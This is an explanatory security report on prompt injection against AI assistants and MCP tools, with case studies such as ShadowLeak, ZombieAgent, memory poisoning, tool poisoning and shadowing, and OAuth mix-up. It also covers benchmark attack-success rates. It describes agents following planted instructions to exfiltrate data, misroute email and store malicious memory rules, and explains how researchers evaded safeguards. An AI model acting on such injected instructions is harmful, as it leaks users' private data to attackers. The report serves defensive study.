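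Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot solve this with server patches alone. It recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and suggests a rule that limits each session to one repository. Under that rule, an agent that has read a public issue cannot then open private code in another repository. The rule would also stop the agent from making a change that affects two of a programmer's own projects. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but its diagnosis does not depend on that software, and users can limit a token to certain repositories without it.

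Claude Desktop asked for approval before each call by default, so the user could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Its test shows that the attack is possible, but it used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, so it does not show how often the models of late 2026 would follow the instructions in the same issue.

### ShadowLeak: data that leaves from OpenAI's servers

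In EchoLeak, the victim's browser sent the request that carried the data out, and her employer might have been able to monitor it there. The security company Radware found an attack on ChatGPT that avoided the victim's computer altogether. The attack, described in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, targeted Deep Research, a feature that spends five to thirty minutes gathering material for a report. A user could let the feature read her Gmail account as well as the web.

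The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When she asked Deep Research to go through her recent mail, it read the instructions, found an employee's name and address in another message, and opened a web address that contained these details and pointed to the attacker's server. Because OpenAI's computers made the request, the employer's web filters and the monitoring software on the user's laptop could not detect it. Nothing unusual appeared on her screen.

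The researchers' first attempts failed. The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside web address, even when they presented it as the user's own wish. It treated the address as suspicious and tried to search for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then learned which tool the agent used to open pages and wrote an email telling it to use that tool and to keep trying if it failed. They also told the agent to encode the personal data first, on the pretext that this would protect the data. As a result, the part of the system that opened web pages received a meaningless-looking string instead of a recognisable name and address.

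The finished email resembled the messages con artists write to people. It claimed the agent had full authorisation, described the attacker's server as part of a compliance system, and warned that the report would be deficient if the agent did not finish the task. Radware says this version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but does not give the number of tests.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware at the time, then acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced the discovery on 18 September. The tests used Gmail, but Radware expected the method to work with other connectors that bring outside text to the agent, including calendars, shared files and GitHub.

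### ZombieAgent: closing one exit leaves others

To prevent attacks of this kind, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing a web address before opening it. If an email contained a link, ChatGPT could open that exact link but could not add a name, a password or anything else to it. This rule looks sound because the attacker writes the link before knowing the secret.

On 26 September 2025, eight days after announcing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around the rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that the attacker could supply a fixed link for each letter, each digit and the space character. The injected instructions told ChatGPT to open the links in the order that spelled out the secret. ChatGPT never altered a link, but the attacker could read the secret from the order in which the requests reached his server.

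OpenAI's rule controlled what each address contained, but ChatGPT could still convey information by choosing which address to open. With 37 links to choose from, each request can carry up to log₂ 37, or about 5.2, bits. This is slow compared with sending a whole file, but a password or a home address is only a few dozen characters long. The same is true of any action that an outsider can observe and that the model can choose based on private data, so a vendor who blocks one such action has to consider all the others.

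OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, almost twelve weeks after the report, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026. According to the press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, the fix limits ChatGPT's ability to open links that come from emails. This fix is better than the first because it restricts which links ChatGPT can open as well as their contents. It would not protect an assistant that can publish a pull request, as in the GitHub case, or send an email on its own.

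Radware also described how the attack could spread. The injected instructions can make ChatGPT collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker, whose server then emails the same instructions to each of those people. Greshake and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that assistants that can read mail might spread injections like a computer worm. In Radware's version, the attacker's server sends the new messages, so the assistant needs no permission to send mail.

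### Instructions that stay in memory

An email containing injected instructions normally affects only the session in which the assistant reads it. But ChatGPT has a memory feature, on by default, that stores facts about the user for later conversations. If an attacker can add an instruction to that memory, the model will read it in every new chat.

OpenAI had anticipated this and added two restrictions. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use its memory in the same chat, so an email could not change its memory directly. It also could not open an attacker's link that was stored in memory. Radware got around both restrictions. It put its instructions in a file, which ChatGPT could read without using a connector, and the user had to share the file with ChatGPT only once. ChatGPT then saved two rules in its memory: to look for an email with a certain subject whenever the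 user wrote something and follow the instructions in it, and to save any sensitive information that the user shared.

The first rule worked because OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connector, but not from using a connector after reading its memory. The stored rule did not need to contain a link, because the links were in the attacker's email. The attacker could also change the instructions by sending a new email with the same subject.

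The stored rule works somewhat like the refresh token an attacker gets from consent phishing, since he no longer needs to deceive Ruth each time. But the rule is harder for her to find, because it does not appear among the applications connected to her account. Starting a new chat does not remove it. If she disconnected her mail, the assistant could no longer read the attacker's messages, but the rule would remain and could take effect again when she reconnected. She would have to find it in the assistant's stored memories and delete it.

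A false memory can also do harm without any further message from the attacker. Radware showed that it could alter medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory and so cause the assistant to give harmful advice, without any data leaving the account. Siu and colleagues give a workplace example in which a malicious document causes an agent to store a false memory that an employee has temporary administrator rights. When she later asks for access to a database, the agent grants it. She is a genuine user and her request may be innocent, so checking the source of the request would reveal nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the agent would need a record of where the memory came from.

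The security company Tenable separately found several flaws that could have let attackers steal private information from ChatGPT users' memories and chat histories, in some cases after the user had only asked a question. Attackers can therefore use memory to store instructions and can also steal the private data in it.

### Spreadsheets that reach other spreadsheets

Outside documents can carry injections into office programs, as emails can into inboxes. People often import figures from suppliers, public datasets and colleagues without reading every cell. In May 2026, less than a month after OpenAI launched a ChatGPT extension for Google Sheets, the security company PromptArmor reported that instructions hidden in a single sheet could take control of the extension, which already had more than 185,000 downloads.

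According to PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, the attack could take data from the workbook that contained the injected text and from other workbooks in the victim's account. A user who opened a supplier's price table could therefore expose a payroll file that she had not opened. The attack worked without any approval request, even when the user had told the extension to ask before ChatGPT edited a workbook. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

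PromptArmor has documented similar attacks on other spreadsheet assistants. In Claude for Excel, an injection in an imported dataset led the assistant to insert a formula that loaded an image from the attacker's server. The image's address contained a summary of the victim's confidential financial figures, so the software sent them to the attacker when it requested the image, as in EchoLeak. PromptArmor describes a nearly identical attack on the spreadsheet program made by Ramp, a financial software company, which also succeeded without a human's approval.

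These products combine the parts of the trifecta in one program. A spreadsheet holds private data, often includes text from outside, and has formulas that can request web addresses. Such formulas existed long before AI assistants, but a person had to write them. An assistant that can edit cells may write one if it follows instructions in a stranger's dataset.

### An assistant that phishes its own user

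PromptArmor found that injected text in a sheet could also produce a phishing overlay, a false display that covers part of the real one to trick the user into giving something away. This lets the attacker use the assistant to ask the user for things the assistant cannot reach itself.

Greshake and colleagues had warned of this in 2023. They expected that injected text could make a model recommend a fraudulent website or ask the user for her password, and that people might believe a search assistant more readily than an unexpected email. They also noted that ChatGPT could turn an attacker's text into a link whose visible wording hid its real address.

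Suppose Ruth's assistant can read her mail but cannot access files, send messages or load images. When she asks for a summary, a stranger's email leads the model to end it with a notice that her calendar connection has expired and a link to restore it. The link might open a copy of a sign-in page that records her password, the genuine consent screen for the attacker's application, or a page that gives her a device code to enter. If she follows the steps, the attacker receives his own credentials and no longer needs the assistant.

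Ruth has good reason to believe the notice. Her assistant does send her back for approval when it needs another permission, and connections do expire. She asked for the summary, and all but its last paragraph is accurate. The usual advice to be wary of unexpected messages from strangers hardly applies, because the stranger's message reached her in the assistant's words.

Restricting the assistant's tools does not prevent this, because the model only has to display text. The application could refuse to show links that come from outside material, or could show its real permission requests in a part of the window where the model cannot write. Ruth can protect herself by ignoring any link in an answer that asks her to sign in or reconnect, and checking the assistant's settings page to see whether the connection has expired.

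## What can a hostile tool do once it is connected?

An attacker who runs one of the assistant's tools can reach the model more reliably than a stranger who sends an email, which the assistant may never read. The AI application gives the model a description of every connected tool, and the tool's program handles whatever the model sends it. The user may have connected a hostile tool by mistake, or a tool she trusted may have changed since she approved it.

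### How hostile tools reach users

Many MCP servers are small programs that users download from public package registries such as npm, the JavaScript registry. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) examined 127 installation guides and identified four ways a malicious server could reach users: a name that closely resembles a genuine one (34%), a compromised component inside a popular server (28%), a tutorial that points to a malicious copy (23%), and a poorly vetted extension marketplace (15%). The percentages come from guides, not recorded attacks, so they don't show which route attackers use most. 73% of the guides told readers to run code directly from GitHub without checking its integrity.

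One-click installation adds another risk because it fills in the client's settings, including the command that starts the server on the user's computer. An attacker can supply a command that also does something else. The Model Context Protocol security guidance requires the client to show the whole command, label it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. Ruth can refuse an installation she did not expect, but she probably cannot tell a harmful command from an ordinary one.

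### A malicious server in public use

In September 2025 researchers found what The Hacker News (2025) reported as the first malicious MCP server in real use. Postmark, an email delivery service, had published the code of its own MCP server on GitHub but says it had not released the server on npm. A developer copied the code and uploaded it to npm on 15 September as "postmark-mcp". Version 1.0.16, released two days later, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address.

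This attack could work without misleading the model. If Ruth had used the server, her assistant would have asked it to email a customer, and the server would have sent the message to both the customer and the attacker. The assistant would have received confirmation that the email had been sent. An approval prompt could not have shown the extra address, because the server added it after receiving the call.

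Nobody knows how many people installed the malicious version. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads across all versions of the package, but one user can download a package several times without ever using it. Koi, the security company that discovered the extra line, counted 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected by assuming, without any supporting measurement, that a fifth of the downloads were in active use. Koi also says the tool had become part of developers' daily work over 15 clean versions, which is hard to reconcile with an upload only two days before the malicious release.

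The code was clearly malicious. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists it as malware, and Spectra Assure's *postmark-mcp* records reports from several other organisations. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but installed copies kept working. Users had to remove the server themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent through it.

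Pinning a package (staying on one version until the user chooses to change it) would have protected anyone already using version 1.0.15. But pinning also delays security fixes, and it would not have helped someone who first installed the server on 18 September. A registry that reviewed both publishers and updates could have protected new users too. In this case, asking Postmark whether the package was its own would have been enough.

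### Tool poisoning: instructions in the description

When a client connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts. The AI application adds these to the model's context so that the model can choose a tool. In tool poisoning, the attacker puts malicious instructions in the description, and the model may follow them as it may follow instructions in an email.

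Suppose Ruth connects a tool that tells the time, approving it by its name. The assistant also receives the tool's description, which Ruth may never have seen. The description includes an instruction, presented as a security check, to read a private key file before doing anything with her documents. When Ruth later asks the assistant to create a document, it first reads the key using the genuine file tool she already has, without the time tool ever running.

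A poisoned tool can also collect information that the model finds elsewhere. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that adds two numbers but has a third input for text. The tool's description told the model to fill that input with the contents of private files. Some clients ask the user to approve each call, but in Claude Desktop and the programming assistant Cline, the user had to scroll sideways to see the full inputs. A user who saw only the two numbers and clicked "Approve" could have sent the files without knowing it.

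Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the company used it for three techniques: hidden instructions, "rug pulls" and tool shadowing. The company's demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible in particular set-ups, and later researchers measured how often they worked.

A client can defend against hidden instructions by displaying the full tool description before approval and scanning it for suspicious commands. Of the seven clients that Huang and colleagues tested, five did no such scanning and two did it only partially. Scanning can catch crude attacks, but legitimate descriptions also tell the model what to do, so the scanner has to distinguish useful instructions from harmful ones.

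### A description that changes after approval

An attacker can get past the first review by offering a harmless tool and changing it later. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through MCP, calls this a rug pull and defines it as a change in a tool's behaviour after the user has come to trust it. The attacker may change the tool's description, which the client can see, or the code behind the tool, as happened with postmark-mcp.

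If a client remembers only the name of a server Ruth approved, it won't ask her again when that name starts a different program. *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* summarises Belt's earlier finding that Claude Code stored approvals this way. Someone who could edit its settings could make an approved name start a different program without a new approval request. Anthropic considered this outside the threats it set out to prevent. That is defensible if the attacker already controls the user's computer, but less so if the settings arrive in a shared project that other people can edit.

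To detect a changed description, the client can store a hash, or short fingerprint, of the approved text and compare it with the hash of the text it receives at each connection. If the two differ, the client withholds the tool until the user approves the new version. It should show the user what changed, because with only the tool's name in the prompt, she would again be approving a description she hadn't seen. But honest developers also revise their descriptions, and a user who sees many harmless changes may start approving them without reading.

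A fingerprint of a tool's description does not detect changes to the tool's code. The postmark-mcp developer could add the hidden recipient without changing the description the model read. If a server runs on Ruth's own computer, the client can also fingerprint the program and the command that starts it. The client cannot do this for a hosted server, because the program runs on the operator's computers.

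### One server's description can alter calls to another

Tool descriptions from different servers normally sit together in the model's context, so one server can influence how the model uses another's tools. This is called tool shadowing. Suppose Ruth has connected her company's mail server and a hostile weather service. The weather tool's description contains an instruction to send all outgoing mail through a "relay" address. When Ruth asks the assistant to email a contract to a colleague, the model may put that address in the recipient field.

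The mail server receives a valid token and a properly formed request, so it sends the contract to the attacker. The weather service has no permission to read or send Ruth's mail, and audience binding stops it from using her mail token. It needs neither the permission nor the token, because it can influence the model that makes the call. Reducing the weather service's permissions would therefore not prevent the attack.

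Maloyan and Namiot measured interference between servers with three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The attacks worked through tool descriptions, tool results and other server messages. They succeeded 58.4% of the time when one of two servers was hostile, and 78.3% of the time when one of five was. Each server Ruth adds, even an honest one, can give the attacker more to use.

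Separating the servers made attacks less successful but also made the assistant less useful. With no separation, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and the assistant completed 94.2% of its tasks. When the system asked the user before moving data between servers, attack success fell to 31.7% and task completion to 87.4%. Forbidding the movement cut attack success to 8.7%, but task completion fell to 61.8% because many legitimate tasks need two tools to work together. The value of asking the user depends on how carefully users answer the prompts, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

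Maloyan and Namiot also studied sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the client for a response from the model. In the early version of MCP they examined, a server could label its own text as the user's. None of the three clients they checked showed users the difference between the server's text and their own. Attacks through sampling succeeded in 58.3% to 72.1% of cases, depending on the model. A client can reduce the risk by marking the server's text with the server's name, for both the user and the model.

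### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. It combined 353 genuine tools from 45 real MCP servers with poisoned tools to produce 1,348 test cases, and gave each model an ordinary request. The attack success rate is the share of valid responses in which the model called a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action.

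Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and a Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off had the lowest, 5.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the attacker in 34.3% of cases and explicitly refused in fewer than 3%, the highest refusal rate in the test. Most failures occurred because the model ignored the instructions, not because it recognised them as dangerous. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. These calls did not count as successes, but they could still be harmful if the tool's code was malicious.

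Changing one detail of a requested action was the most effective method, with an average success rate of 46.7%. For example, the shadowing attack on Ruth's email changes only the recipient.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their strongest evidence is that switching on reasoning increased the attack success rate in all four Qwen3 models, from 14.0% to 41.8% in the smallest. Model size was a less reliable guide, since the largest Qwen3 model was less vulnerable than the next largest when both used reasoning. Marking the malicious instructions as important cut the success rate of attacks that altered details from 47.7% to 6.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but slightly increased the average across all models.

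*When the Manual Lies* (2026), a smaller benchmark, found much higher rates. It ran 32 cases five times each through Cline, using eight models from 2024 and 2025. Attacks intended to leak sensitive information succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. These attacks differed from those in MCPTox, so the results do not show that models had become more vulnerable.

Newer models resist some poisoned descriptions better than older models do, but not others. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools offered by web pages on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one attack that relied on the tool's description, these models' average rate of malicious calls was 17%, compared with 35% for two older models. In another such attack, the rate was 36% for both groups. Better judgement about wording did little to help in the two attacks that depended only on the hostile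 tool being present, where the newer models called the tool in 94% and 100% of cases.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 through 12 frameworks (software kits for building agents). Across six of the frameworks, attacks succeeded in 4.6% to 24.1% of completed tests. The models received identical instructions and tool definitions, but four frameworks did not support GPT-5.5 and some tests ended in errors, so the frameworks' rates are not all based on the same set of tests.

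### Seven clients, four attacks

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists *MCP Security Bench* as an ICLR 2026 conference paper. The benchmark also compares models, whereas Huang and colleagues compared clients, the applications people use. In November 2025 they connected seven clients to a hostile server and tried four attacks. They rated a result "unsafe" if the attack worked undetected, "partial" if it met warnings or limits, and "safe" if the client or model prevented it.

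| Client | Model | Read private files | Log the user's activity | Create a disguised link | Run a downloaded script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Several, default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
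| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Cursor accounted for four of the unsafe results. The script test is harder to interpret than the others, because Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly instructed to. Gemini CLI and Claude Code were safe in the disguised-link test because they work in a text terminal that could not produce such links.

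Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their study cannot show this, because the clients did not all use the same model. The researchers also attribute several of the safe results to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cline did well against three of the four attacks in their tests, but in *When the Manual Lies* it carried out most of the malicious actions with older models, including Claude 4 Sonnet. The attacks were different, but the contrast suggests that much of Cline's apparent protection came from the newer model. A user could therefore lose that protection by switching models within Cline.

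### A genuine sign-in page and a stolen code

A hostile server can also use a mix-up attack to steal access during sign-in, before the model uses any of its tools. Belt describes how this could work in MCP:

1. Ruth adds the address of a hostile MCP server. It tells her assistant that she must sign in and names an authorisation server that the attacker also controls.
2. That authorisation server gives the assistant the sign-in address of a genuine provider, such as Google, but gives the attacker's own address for exchanging codes for tokens.
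3. Ruth signs in on the genuine page and approves the request. The provider sends the one-time code back to her assistant.
4. The assistant sends the code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it at the genuine provider and receives a token for her account.

PKCE does not prevent this, because the assistant sends its secret along with the code. Redirect URI matching does not help either, because the provider sent the code to the correct address. The attacker needs a client ID that the genuine provider will accept with the assistant's redirect URI, but a provider that lets anyone register an application would issue one.

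Belt tested the attack against MCP's software kit using his own sign-in page. The test showed that the kit would send the code and the secret to the attacker, but he did not try the final exchange at a real provider. He says Anthropic confirmed the attack was viable and closed his report as a duplicate.

Belt found that the kit did not check the issuer named in the authorisation server's metadata. That check alone would not stop the attack above, because the metadata can correctly name the attacker's server as the issuer and still list Google's sign-in page.

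Comparing issuers after Ruth signs in is the check that helps. The July 2026 revision requires it when the provider supplies its identifier. The assistant has recorded the attacker's issuer, so Google's identifier would not match, and the assistant would stop before sending the code. If the provider omits its identifier, Ruth remains exposed.

Belt also proposes requiring the sign-in page and the token address to share the issuer's domain. This would catch the simplest version of the attack, but the attacker could list a sign-in page on his own domain that redirects the browser to the genuine one. The requirement would also reject any honest provider that uses separate domains. Tabata notes another July rule, which ties client credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. This prevents an assistant from presenting one provider's credentials to another but does not replace the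 check on the returned code.

### Programs on the user's own computer

A local MCP server runs on the user's computer, usually with all of the user's privileges. If it is malicious, it can read documents and saved keys and send them elsewhere without involving the model. The assistant's approval prompts cover only the calls the model makes, not what the server does in the background. Token scopes don't limit the server either, because it can open the user's files directly without a token.

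The main defense is a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends, but does not require, that clients start local servers with minimal access and let users grant more. Huang and colleagues could not confirm a sandbox in any of the seven clients, but they relied on documentation for this rather than testing, so some of the clients may have had one.

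A sandbox has to allow what the tool needs for its work. Ruth can limit a document tool to one folder to keep it away from her keys, but the tool can still misuse everything in that folder. A sandbox would not have stopped postmark-mcp from copying mail either, because the server had to contact Postmark to send messages and could add the extra recipient to the same request.

A remote server can sometimes reach the user's computer through a flaw in the client. *MCPSecBench* (2025) reproduced CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in the client program mcp-remote that let a hostile server run any command on the user's machine. A server can also supply a sign-in address that contains code or a command. The guidance requires clients to accept only web addresses and to open them without passing them through the system's command interpreter.

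During sign-in, a hostile server can also direct a client running on a company's servers to an address inside the company's network. The client may fetch data from that address, which outsiders cannot reach and which may hold credentials for the company's cloud account. The guidance recommends blocking private addresses and checking redirects, since a public address can forward the client to a private one.

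Even a non-malicious local server can be exposed to other programs or to web pages the user visits. The guidance advises developers to use a direct channel between the client and the server, or to require a token if the server listens for network connections.

### What the user still has to trust

Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension in which servers present signed certificates and the user must authorise data transfers between servers. In their tests, it reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. A certificate lets the client check who runs a server and which capabilities the issuer has approved, but not what the operator will do with the data. For open-source servers, the proposal ties certificates to package registry accounts and verifies the maintainer's identity. According to Koi, the postmark-mcp developer used his real name and had a history of legitimate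 projects, so he might well have qualified for a certificate.

A reviewed registry moves part of this trust to the reviewers. They can reject lookalike names and inspect new versions, but they may miss one harmful line in an update. They usually have even less to examine with a hosted server, because the operator can change the code without publishing anything. Ruth also has to trust the results a server returns, since a hostile mail tool could hide a message or falsely report that it had sent one.

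She can limit how many parties she has to trust by choosing a server run by the company that already holds her data. If her mail provider offers its own MCP server, connecting it does not give another operator access to her mail. Connecting a server from an unknown developer gives that developer access too, even if the server's description is harmless and every sign-in check works.

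## How often does prompt injection succeed, in tests and against real targets?

In tests from the second half of 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts could make the most resistant models follow planted instructions in 2% to 3% of cases, and the least resistant in 94%. The results depend heavily on the attacks, the assistant's tools and the protections around the model. There is much less evidence about attacks on real users.

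### How researchers build a test

A test needs an ordinary task for the assistant, a piece of planted text and a goal for the attacker. A researcher might ask an assistant to summarise Ruth's mail, hide instructions in one of the messages, and define the attacker's goal as getting the price list sent to an outside address. A program then checks whether the price list was sent and whether the summary was any good.

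The second score matters because an assistant could resist every attack by refusing to read mail. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar case, in a test of Prompt Guard, a classifier that labels text as suspicious or harmless. In this test, it discarded every email or document it flagged. It blocked slightly more attacks than a rival defence, but under attack the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

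Two early benchmarks for agents with tools, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, appeared in 2024. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) explains that both plant attacks in tool outputs and typically count an attack as successful if an explicit malicious instruction leads the model to make a tool call that breaks the rules. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) cites an early study by Liu and colleagues in which 50% to 80% of attacks succeeded across different models and tasks, though most early research studied chatbots rather than agents that can act.

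A published benchmark becomes less useful as developers train their models against its attacks. OpenAI has dropped two of its injection tests because recent models score near the maximum. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, tries to avoid this problem by keeping its test items private and collecting new attacks through public prize competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one large competition of this kind. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government bodies that test AI helped write the paper.

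Success rates also depend on the style of attack. ConVerse, a 2026 benchmark, hides malicious requests in plausible conversations between two agents instead of using obvious commands. Privacy violations occurred in up to 88% of cases and security breaches in up to 60%, according to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian.

### What recent models score

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both include a Gray Swan test that covers coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen. Both companies also ran their own tests. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* repeats some of the tracker's injection results from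 the news site TechCrunch.

Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 figures directly from Anthropic's card. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds the size of the test and the browser results. In the rows with 15 attempts, attack success is the chance that at least one attempt works.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success |
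|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, published by Anthropic | 1 | Unclear | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, published by Anthropic | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Unclear | Off | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Unclear | On | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, published by OpenAI | 15 | On | 8.5% |
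| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average for single attacks | Unclear | 0.21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Unclear | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | Unclear | 94.3% |

Anthropic and OpenAI used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks, so the table doesn't show that Opus 5 resists attacks four times as well as Astra. The selection can change the results considerably. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has an attack success rate after 15 attempts of 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Comparisons within one card are more reliable. Opus 5 had a lower rate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8 (5.5%), on Anthropic's selection, and Astra had a lower rate than Sol (27.0%) on OpenAI's. The Opus 5 figures don't measure the resistance of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released later.

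The success rate against the same model can also vary widely by setting. The technology news site VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

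Safeguards seem to account for much of the improvement in browsers. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. Opus 5 is much more resistant without safeguards, but its 0% attack success rate also depends on them. Ruth has that protection only if the product she uses includes the safeguards.

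Zero successes in 129 scenarios still leaves some doubt about the true success rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an assistant meets, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time. But the sample is not random, because Anthropic chose the scenarios, and a criminal will look for situations that the company did not think of.

Gray Swan is only partly independent of the developers. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) states that it funds its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it also carries out private evaluations for AI companies. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model nonetheless had the worst injection score that iAfrica reports. Nemotron is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it, and a company that does so has to add its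 own protections.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says its attacks succeeded against models from every provider, and that no other known benchmark had succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker reports a 2.5% success rate against Carbon within 15 attacks, so the claim about Carbon is no longer true and may never have been. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, but its results are still a useful warning that a model that resists nearly all of one set of attacks may fail on another.

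### Why a low rate may not be safe

Few attackers stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* attempts fail. With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the attacker has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured a 1% rate against an attacker who combined several known techniques, and that this rate is still a meaningful risk.

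Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model at three numbers of attempts:

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted from the first rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

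The measured rate rises more slowly because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeed in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99, giving an average success rate of 1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will still have succeeded in only 1% of them, rather than the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance. The first attempt against a user in the vulnerable scenario will still succeed. Repeating similar wording also slows the rise, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist a close copy of it.

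An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than one who makes independent attempts. Defences that held against fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones. In an experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, ready-made emails got an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send mail without permission in 0.67% of cases. A second model then wrote new emails and revised them after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per case, and succeeded in 96.7% of 150 cases. At the original rate, 45 independent attempts per case would have succeeded in only about 26% of cases.

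Persistence explains only part of the difference, because the attacking model's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The model had also seen the assistant's standing instructions, which a criminal might not have. An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email, even a harmless acknowledgement. The results therefore do not mean that 97% of attempts to steal Ruth's files would succeed, but they do show that a low success rate for ready-made attacks proves little.

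The best emails also worked unchanged against other companies' models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker can practise on one model before targeting a victim who uses another. He can also practise on his own account with the same product, so the message Ruth receives may be his hundredth version. Radware's researchers refined their ShadowLeak email by this kind of trial and error.

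Attackers also vary in skill, so an average success rate across all of them will understate the danger from the best. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model. Gray Swan's competitions also cover jailbreaks, in which the person typing tries to get a model to break its own rules, so this figure is not a rate for prompt injection alone.

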